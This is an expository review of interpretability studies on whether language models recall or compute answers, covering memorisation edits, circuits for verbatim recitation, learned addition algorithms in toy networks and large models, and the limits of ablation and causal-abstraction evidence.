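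Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to infer a numerical rule from examples in the prompt. With long training, the transformers memorised the rules in their training set and got worse at new ones. Deleting flat directions from one MLP layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules but reduced performance on the memorised ones. Doing the same to an attention layer only harmed performance. These results support the general principle, but the experiments didn't test recitation of text, facts or sums, so the evidence for the order of those tasks still comes mainly from OLMo-2.

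*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied a different kind of curvature, which measures sensitivity to changes in the input instead of the weights. This curvature showed when an image generator began to memorise, but not how often the generator had copied a particular image.

### A direction for reasoning in the activations

Recall and reasoning could also differ in the activations, even if they use the same weights. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a difference in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored questions from a broad test from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning), and the researchers split them at 0.5. They added mathematics problems to the reasoning set $R$ and factual questions to the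 memory set $M$. For each layer they then subtracted one average from the other:

$$r=\frac1{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}h(x)-\frac1{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the residual stream at the last token of question $x$.

The direction $r$ separated the two sets in all four families, in English and Chinese. Positions along $r$ correlated with GPT-4o's scores, with rank correlations of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which need both remembered commands and reasoning, fell near the boundary. Like the curvature study, these results suggest a continuum between recall and reasoning.

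Hong and colleagues then added a multiple of $r$ to the activations while a model answered reasoning questions, and subtracted a multiple of $r$ while it answered memory questions. This usually improved the scores, but by very different amounts. Gemma 2 9B's score on the reasoning part of the broad test rose from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent, while OLMo-2 7B's score on GSM8K rose only from 11.5 to 12.3 per cent.

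A better test of what the direction does used GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems. Steering the models away from reasoning lowered their accuracy more on the altered problems than on the originals. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the originals in training and could partly rely on memory. Steering also raised Llama's accuracy from 0 to 21 per cent on 184 questions chosen because it had answered them wrongly. This gain is weaker evidence than it appears, because accuracy could not fall below 0 and almost any disturbance that changed the answers could have raised it.

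The direction may reflect the kind of question the model has received rather than the reasoning itself. Hong and colleagues also counted arithmetic as reasoning from the start, but Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged arithmetic more than most factual recall. Both results could be right. In the sheep problem, working out which numbers to add may depend on what $r$ measures, while adding them depends on the flat directions that the edit deleted.

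### Damage in both directions

If damage stops a model from reciting but leaves its reasoning intact, recitation may just be more fragile than reasoning. Neuropsychologists who want to show that two abilities are separate therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs only the first ability and another impairs only the second. The curvature edit shows only one of these two effects.

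Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, identified layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active on either recall or reasoning tasks, and switched them off. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15 per cent and reasoning by 2 per cent. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14 per cent and recall by 3 per cent.

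This is the right design, but the study had only 30 prompts of each type, so a drop of 15 per cent is about four or five questions. The abstract lists three model families, but the experiment's description lists only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers specialise in recall and later ones in reasoning, but two of the three layers they consistently classified as reasoning layers were layers 1 and 2.

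The prompts differ in other ways too. One recall prompt is "What is the capital of France?" In the paired reasoning prompt, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. Because this prompt contains the answer, components that respond to it may be copying "Europe" from the context, which is closer to looking up an answer than to reasoning.

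### Recitation with general machinery

The best evidence against separate weights for memory comes from *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024), which started from partly trained Pythia models and continued training two copies of each. One copy was trained on the normal data, and the other on almost the same data with some new passages inserted repeatedly. Comparing the two showed what learning those passages had changed.

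Models trained for longer, and so better at language, memorised longer stretches of the inserted text. Most models also memorised normal passages better than the same passages with their tokens shuffled. Word order shouldn't have helped if memorising were just storing strings. The copy that had not been trained on the passages could predict about a quarter of the memorised tokens.

For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues moved activations from the copy that had memorised a passage into the copy that hadn't. They wanted to know whether a layer in the second copy could do the same work as the corresponding layer in the first. Let $p_{\text{out}}$ be the success rate when they inserted the first copy's activations after the layer, $p_{\text{in}}$ the rate when they inserted them before it, so that the second copy's own layer had to process them, and $p_{\text{none}}$ the rate when that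 layer received its usual input. Their measure was

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}.$$

If the three rates are 50, 34 and 10 per cent, $R$ is 0.6, so the layer that never learned the passage produces 60 per cent of the effect. In a model with 160 million parameters, $R$ was above 0.5 for most attention and MLP layers. It was around 0.3 for a few early layers, which probably store some of the memorised information.

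Huang and colleagues conclude that recitation is intertwined with general language ability and will be very hard to remove without harming the model. They are convincing that the two are intertwined, but it doesn't quite follow that recitation will be so hard to remove. The two copies came from the same partly trained model, so most of their layers were bound to work alike, and the small remaining difference was enough to let one of them recite the passage. A memory could be a small addition to general mechanisms that handle most of the recitation, and removing it might leave those mechanisms usable.

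On this account, a model needs general language ability to recite a text, but that ability doesn't have to depend on having memorised any particular text. That would explain why Merullo and colleagues could suppress so much memorised text and keep most of the model's reasoning.

Huang and colleagues also showed that a model can seem to have forgotten a passage when it hasn't. After two methods of removal, GPT-Neo 125M could still recite 22 per cent of the target passages in full from the original prompts. When the researchers moved the starting point or replaced words with similar ones, it could recite 56 per cent. Merullo and colleagues also moved the starting point when they tested their own edit, and the average matching stretch grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have removed memories completely.

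*AI Engram* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of removing a particular memory. It turns neuroscientists' criteria for an engram into equations, then calculates the trace of a chosen memory in one step, using the K-FAC approximation and the further assumption that all output directions matter equally. The paper reports that subtracting this trace cleanly erased a target concept from networks, including language models with billions of parameters. If such erasures also survive altered prompts and further training, they will be good evidence that some memories are less entangled than Huang and colleagues feared.

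### The moment a recitation begins

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the connections that make a model start reciting memorised text. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M could continue perfectly for 50 tokens, then shortened each prompt until the model no longer continued with the original text. For example, after a sentence about a wrestler and the words "He competed", the original continued with "at", but the model predicted "in".

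They looked for one circuit that governs this choice and another that keeps the model on the memorised path once it has started. The first needed 141 connections, or 0.43 per cent of the model's total, and the second only 14. Interfering with the first circuit also disrupted recitations already under way, reducing the model's accuracy in predicting the next memorised token from 97 to 12 per cent. The smaller circuit had much less control over whether a recitation began.

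Interfering with either circuit also suppressed memorised computer code and web text, but using the circuits to restore memorised text was far less effective. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger controls when the model recites, while the text itself is stored more widely. If so, disabling the trigger would leave the memory in place, much as the edits that Huang and colleagues tested did.

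The circuits may be less well defined than their small size suggests. They worked when the researchers replaced activations with ones from carefully matched prompts, but performed poorly when the replacements were zeros or averages. The passages are also mostly formulaic, such as short biographies of Olympic athletes, so the circuits may partly be circuits for continuing a template.

### A core without the knowledge

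Andrej Karpathy, who formerly worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, hopes to separate knowledge from reasoning in practice. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, he suggested that AI agents might do better in unfamiliar situations if they knew less. He wants to remove some of their knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". In the fuller wording given by Global Advisors' *Quote*, this core would contain the algorithms and strategies of problem-solving. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* describes the goal as a model with a few billion parameters that sacrifices as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for capability.

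In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger thezvi accepts that storing less knowledge would save computing but doubts that knowledge is a hindrance. thezvi thinks someone equally clever who knew far less would in practice be rather foolish. A model can look up a missing fact only if it knows enough to notice the gap. Even understanding a pronoun can require knowledge of the world, as Arora and Goyal's example of the councilmen shows.

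Karpathy's idea can be tested by checking whether a core matches the full model on problems that supply all the necessary facts and does better than it in unfamiliar situations. Merullo and colleagues' edited model is a crude first attempt at a core. It did about as well as the original on one set of science questions that came with a relevant fact (89.4 per cent against 88.8). But its average on 27 varied and mostly reasoning-based tasks fell from 49.9 to 47.5 per cent, so losing some knowledge brought no general benefit. It could also still recall many facts and had lost some of its ability to add, which surely belongs in a core.

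Goodfire suggests applying the edit and then training the model to recover useful abilities such as arithmetic. If brief training on arithmetic restored that ability without bringing back the memorised passages, that would be better evidence that the two are separable than the edit alone. Training a small model from scratch to reason well and know enough could also give Karpathy what he wants, but it wouldn't show that knowledge can be separated from reasoning in a model that has already learned both together.

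## Whether a model remembers sums or computes them

Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged arithmetic, but it did not show whether the deleted directions had stored answers or a method for computing them. Addition is a good task for studying the difference because the rule is well known and the table of two-digit sums is small. Researchers can therefore work out in advance how a network would behave if it looked up sums in a stored table and how it would behave if it followed a procedure. They began with networks small enough to reverse-engineer.

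### From a table to a rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, where totals start again from 0 after 112, much as hours start again after 12. The networks trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, their accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed jump is the grokking that Patel and Chollet argued about. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

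A table of the training sums wouldn't contain the answers to the other 70 per cent, so the networks must have learned a method. Nanda and colleagues recovered it from the weights. The method adds numbers as angles, like hours on a clock. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The network that they studied most closely used five such circles. On circle $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $2\pi ka/113$, where $k$ is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. On the circle with $k=14$, 36 is at 165.7° and 59 is at 111.5°. The angles add up to 277.2°, which is where 95 is. The network stores sines and cosines instead of angles, so it has to add the angles through identities such as

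$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y.$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\Big),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each circle. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. One circle isn't enough, because on the circle with $k=14$ the wrong answer 103 is only about three degrees from 95 and scores 0.998. If all five circles have equal weight, 95 scores 5 in total and 103 scores about 1.4.

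This formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Nanda and colleagues could then follow the table and the method separately during training by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training sums without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised. Over the next 8,000 it built the rotation method, although its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. That accuracy jumped afterwards, when weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised answers. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or some similar constraint. During those 8,000 passes, the same weights held both the table and the method, and the network's answers to its training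 sums depended on both.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of these circles during training to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some frequencies have a head start in the random initial weights.

### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them used a different method. These networks also placed numbers on circles, but they took the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding the angles. On a clock face, 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 6 + 7 all come to 1, and the halfway points of all three pairs lie on one straight line through the centre. Every total has its own line, so a network can find the total from the line nearest the halfway point. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

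The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the totals differ. A pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when it could use only one of its circles, and 91.4 per cent when it could use three.

Researchers can also use this weakness to tell which method a network uses because, unlike a clock network, a pizza network should be less confident when two numbers are far apart on the circle. In a network whose attention the researchers held constant, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Small changes to a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other.

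Both methods are skills by any reasonable definition, because they answer sums the network has never seen. Whether they are the same skill depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 23 is the only whole number below 30 that leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 3 when divided by 2, 3 and 5 respectively. Each circle likewise narrows down the total, and several circles together determine it.

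### 36 + 59 in Claude

A language model learns addition from text that is mostly about other things, so it needn't use either method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, and mapped how these features influenced one another. They then tested their explanations by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

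The model worked out the approximate size of the answer and its last digit in parallel. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for totals near 92. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which activated a feature for totals ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Children learn to carry the 1, which here would turn eight tens into nine, but in this account the model's estimate of the sum's size makes that step unnecessary. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same kinds of features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's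 own description is therefore poor evidence of whether it remembers or computes. Looking for damage to "the parts that carry the 1" could also mislead, because a model may be able to add without such parts.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was unexpectedly active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Its volumes count from 1959, so the model had to add 36 to 59 to predict the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period started at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes.

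The model has memorised that final digits of 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, just as a child does. But this isn't a memory of 36 + 59, because it applies to 200 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and also to publication dates. By combining it with an estimate of the sum's size, the model can answer a sum that never occurred in training.

The trace is a simplified account of one successful case. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly. The swap from 1995 to 1998 is the most convincing evidence because it changed the original model's output exactly as the explanation predicted.

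### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models neither memorise sums nor use an algorithm. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used activation patching to find a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where MLP layers produce the answer. The circuit accounted for 96 per cent of Llama3-8B's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

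About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough to answer correctly. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range, so it helped with 226 − 68. Others responded when a number was even, or when the result had a certain remainder. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covered from 95 per cent to 66 per cent on average, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less.

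They also looked for a change like grokking in saved copies of Pythia-6.9B and didn't find one. The rules already accounted for most of the correct answers in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and the model gradually added more rules.

Nikankin and colleagues describe the result as "a combination of many memorized rules", but a collection of rules can amount to a procedure. For example, the three crude rules "odd", "a multiple of 5" and "between 90 and 99" together leave only 95. The better reason not to call the model's rules an algorithm is that they are patchy and narrow. The neurons often failed to respond to sums that their rules covered, and a neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with six-digit numbers, whereas column addition works for numbers of any length. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves, and they counted a neuron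 as a match if the overlap was above 60 per cent, so the figure of 91 per cent partly reflects their choices.

*Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, 2026) similarly concludes that models learning multiplication start with shortcuts that depend on few digits and later add more complex ones. For example, the last digit of 36 × 59 depends only on the 6 and the 9, while the middle digits depend on all four digits.

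### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and found something much closer to Nanda and colleagues' clock. On the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent. The researchers proposed that each model represents a number $a$ as

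$$h_a=C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big]^{T},\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100,$$

where $C$ is a table of weights that they fitted to the activations, and the superscript $T$ only turns the row into a column. With a single period $T$, this describes a helix, because the point moves along a line as the number increases and goes round a circle at the same time.

On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the two numbers are at 129.6° and 212.4°, and the angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. The large circle would be enough in principle, but 94 and 96 are less than four degrees from 95 on it, so the small circles help determine the last digit. Claude's separate paths for size and last digit do roughly the same job.

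To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark put a fitted helix into GPT-J in place of the real activations for a number. This restored about 86 per cent as much of the preference for the right answer as the real activations did. In their account, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 copy both numbers' helices to the end of the prompt, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the total, and later layers turn it into a token. GPT-J could still complete 80 per cent of prompts when they kept only 1 per cent of its neurons. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with simple combinations of waves gave about 75 per cent of the performance of the real inputs.

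Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities to combine two helices into one, but they could not isolate this calculation. Their evidence is strong on how the model represents the numbers before and after the addition, but weaker on how it adds them.

### Fourteen o'clock and the fourteenth month

More recently, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) got closer to that step in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month comes six months after August. The model computed 6 + 8 = 14 and then converted 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle with twelve positions and could have moved six places round it.

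The researchers showed this by moving activations between prompts. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to questions about other months, and activations from the question about August made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, to unrelated sums. The model often got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63 per cent of the tests on such failures, the transferred activations still produced the correct total (30 in this example). In those cases the model had added correctly but then failed to find the month, which scoring only the final answers would not have shown.

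Much of the addition took place in 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group computes a different property of the total. For 36 + 59, the groups would need to find that the total is odd, that it is a multiple of 5 and that it ends in 5. Switching off the two neurons that deal with whether the total is odd or even shifted some of the model's probability to neighbouring numbers.

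Feucht and colleagues studied a single model, and they don't explain how it turns 14 into February. They also had to make the circles ten times their normal size to change the answer by adjusting them directly. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work, says this leaves the story "compelling, but incomplete". The reuse of these neurons is still some of the best evidence that a language model has a general ability to add, because a table of sums wouldn't be expected to help with months.

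### Which number goes where

For subtraction, a model must also keep track of the order of the numbers, since 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same symbols. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks do this by combining a vector for each item, or "filler", with a vector for its position, or "role". The representation of the whole is then

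$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b,$$

where $f_i\otimes r_i$ is the table of products of every entry in the filler vector with every entry in the role vector, and $W$ and $b$ rearrange the result. In the simplest case, the fillers are just the numbers 4 and 7 and the roles are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Then 4 − 7 becomes $(4,7)$ and 7 − 4 becomes $(7,4)$, whereas adding the numbers without roles would give 11 both times.

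McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the activations of seven language models and tested one of them, GPT-OSS-20b, on arithmetic, logic, code and language. When they replaced the model's representations with those from the equation, the model's behaviour stayed largely the same. The equation also worked for new combinations of fillers and roles, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence when it was never a subject in the fitting data.

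This suggests that the model doesn't need a separate stored pattern for every expression, which is some evidence of skill. But the equation describes only how the model represents the problem. The rest of the network still has to produce the answer, and it could either calculate it or look it up in a table.

### The grain of description

Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found a clock algorithm. Both can describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to totals ending in 5 follows a memorised rule when considered alone. Its activation also repeats every ten numbers, so together with other neurons it can form part of the circle that the clock algorithm uses.

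Whether a model is using memory or skill likewise depends on the level of description. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to compute 95 if we look at whole sums, but if we look at digits, it remembers that 6 and 9 give a final 5. If we look at weights, even the method is stored, as Chollet pointed out.

Whether a model seems to remember sums or compute them may depend on the level at which it is described, but a claim at any one level can be tested by damaging the network. If a model stores 36 + 59 as a separate item, erasing that item should affect one sum in 10,000. Erasing an entry for 6 and 9 should affect up to 200 sums, as well as the model's prediction of a journal's date. Damaging the circle with period 10 could affect nearly all the sums. Removing 28 neurons from Llama made it answer about 7,100 fewer of 10,000 sums correctly, far too many if each neuron held one answer. Damage to a table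 spread over many shared neurons could also cause widespread errors, but there would be no reason to expect those neurons to track the last digit of the total or help with questions about months.

Nanda and colleagues' network is an even clearer case. It relied on a table of whole sums after 1,400 passes through the data, and on a rotation after 14,000. Both descriptions are at the same level, so the network itself must have changed.

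"Does the model remember sums?" is therefore too vague to have one answer, but whether it stores 36 + 59 separately from 46 + 29 is a factual question. The answer may differ from sum to sum. A model that can add could still have stored very common sums, such as 50 + 50, as whole items, and none of these experiments rules that out. Llama still got 24 per cent of its sums right without the 28 neurons. If most of those sums appear often in ordinary text, it may remember them and compute the rest. If they are no more common than the sums it got wrong, other parts of the network are probably doing some of the adding.

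## Whether the evidence can single out one mechanism

The sums that Llama still got right without its 28 adding neurons could have come from memory or from other parts that add. Researchers can fully agree on what a model does and still not be able to tell how it does it, because different mechanisms can give the same answers and react the same way to damage.

### Two paths to 95

Suppose a model has stored the answer to 36 + 59 and also has a general procedure for adding, and either one alone can produce 95. If one researcher switches off the stored answer and another switches off the procedure, both still see 95. The first concludes that the model computes the sum, and the second that it recalls the answer.

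Barez and colleagues give formulas for two standard tests of a part $S$. Necessity is the share of performance $M$ that the model loses when $S$ is off, and sufficiency is the share that it keeps when only $S$ is on:

$$\mathrm{Nec}(S)=1-\frac{M(S\text{ off})}{M(\text{normal})},\qquad \mathrm{Suf}(S)=\frac{M(\text{only }S\text{ on})}{M(\text{normal})}.$$

| Part tested | Necessity | Sufficiency |
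|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | 0 | 1 |
| Procedure | 0 | 1 |
| Both together | 1 | 1 |

The test of necessity wrongly rules out each path when it is tested alone, although the two together produce the behavior. Testing them as a pair would reveal the mistake, but researchers seldom know which parts to pair, and 200 parts form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three.

Sufficiency gives a better result here, but the scores would be the same if the procedure stayed inactive until the stored answer was missing. The undamaged model would then be producing 95 from memory alone. Ablation alone can't distinguish this model from one whose procedure is normally active. Researchers would also have to check whether the procedure is active in the undamaged model.

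### Self-repair

When part of a real model is disabled, other parts often take over its role. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave the milk to". When they switched off the attention heads that normally supply "Mary", backup heads supplied it instead. Thomas McGrath and colleagues then found that later layers can make up for the loss of an earlier one, and named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates it with a toy model whose output is $y=x+b$, where $x$ comes from the main component and $b$ from a backup. Normally $x$ equals the correct signal, $u$, and the backup adds nothing. If a researcher sets $x$ to zero, the backup supplies $u$ and the output stays the same.

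Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that much of what looks like a backup is a later component that has stopped cancelling part of an earlier one's effect. Suppose one component adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later one always subtracts half of whatever the first adds, leaving a score of 2. Switching off the first component removes both the 4 and the −2 that it caused, so the score falls by only 2. Because the score falls by less than 4, the later component seems to have made up for part of the loss, although it has only stopped subtracting.

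A backup should do nothing until the main signal falls below some level, whereas such a counterweight should respond in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore turned the signal down in steps while four models judged whether statements were true. They measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later part $r$ and fitted a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for none and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. Of 81 parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, with a negative slope. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9 per cent of each part's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the sentences about Mary and John followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

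This is good evidence for the parts they tested, but they picked the 81 for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so genuine backups may exist elsewhere. Either way, ablating a single component understates what it does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes a method that removes the main circuit first, then looks for components that become important without it.

### Necessary for the wrong reason

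Ablation can also implicate parts that have no specific connection to the behaviour. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Engineers already understood the chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check their conclusions. When they removed transistors one at a time, some removals stopped *Donkey Kong* from running but left other video games intact. Each of these transistors only helps with some elementary operation that the game happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors. The methods revealed real structure in the data, but not how the chip processes information.

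Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect carried over to new wordings and new questions. But the preference barely changed when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, because they were almost equally active whatever the country. The preference depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular country, so the zeroing result alone does not show that they help the model recall capitals.

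Yavuz also studied questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons made a model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz looked for this kind of shift in three smaller models by copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone. Qwen3-1.7B then answered "France" instead of "Paris". Across the three models, copying in these activations switched the preference from the final answer to the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases.

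Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough to reverse the preference, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. A claim that "these 12 neurons" produce the effect is therefore true but arbitrary. Such alternatives seemed more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "sure" after seeing some of the results.

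### 45,543 explanations of one tiny network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The network was small enough to try every circuit.

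They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. Reading each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate gave an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that reacted to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

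A simplified example shows how one pair of neurons can have two readings:

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Two readings of the neurons fit every row. In the first, we count neuron 1 as on whenever it is above 0, and neuron 2 as on only when it reaches 3. Neuron 1 then means "at least one input is 1", neuron 2 means "both are 1", and the network outputs 1 when neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. In the second, we count both neurons as on from 2 upwards. Neuron 1 then matches the first input, neuron 2 matches the second, and a later layer must do all the comparing.

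Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations. This is mildly encouraging because a language model does many things with the same weights, but the number no longer clearly fell beyond four functions. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models are very different from their toy networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale needs to show why.

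Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a milder version of it in five Pythia models. They used an automatic search to extract 75 circuits for copying a sequence, where a model that has seen A B C D and later sees A B C should produce D. Some searches used common tokens and others used rare ones. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and in all but the smallest model a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Even repeated searches with similar tokens gave different circuits, so the differences alone do not show that the models handle rare tokens in their own way.

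As a control, they also trained small transformers either to copy a token from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue. In the six models where direct ablation had shown that the two rules used different components, their method found circuits that differed in function as well as in structure. The method can therefore detect a real difference between copying and remembering. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its rival circuits could not replace one another, so such sets of circuits are not always harmless.

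### An algorithm for every network

The search that produced the 159 matches relies on causal abstraction. Under this definition, a network implements an algorithm if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Suppose we think a model carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 59. We look for the part of its activations that represents the carry, and copy the values there into a run on 32 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. If we have found the right part, the answer should change from 86 to 96.

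The carry may not sit in particular neurons, so researchers first translate the activations into new coordinates. If $\varphi$ is the translation, $h$ the activations for 32 + 54 and $s$ those for 36 + 59, the new activations are

$$h'=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h)\ \text{with the carry coordinates taken from}\ \varphi(s)\big).$$

Most researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this limit, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that performs it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network performs the task, and that it is big enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order. It also assumes that different inputs produce different activations, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it.

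Roughly, the last two assumptions allow the translation to contain the algorithm even if the network has nothing like it. The translation can identify the input from the activations and then choose activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues found that they could learn such translations in practice. In untrained Pythia models with random weights, a nonlinear translation perfectly matched the models to an algorithm for deciding whether Mary or John gets the milk, even though the models couldn't do the task.

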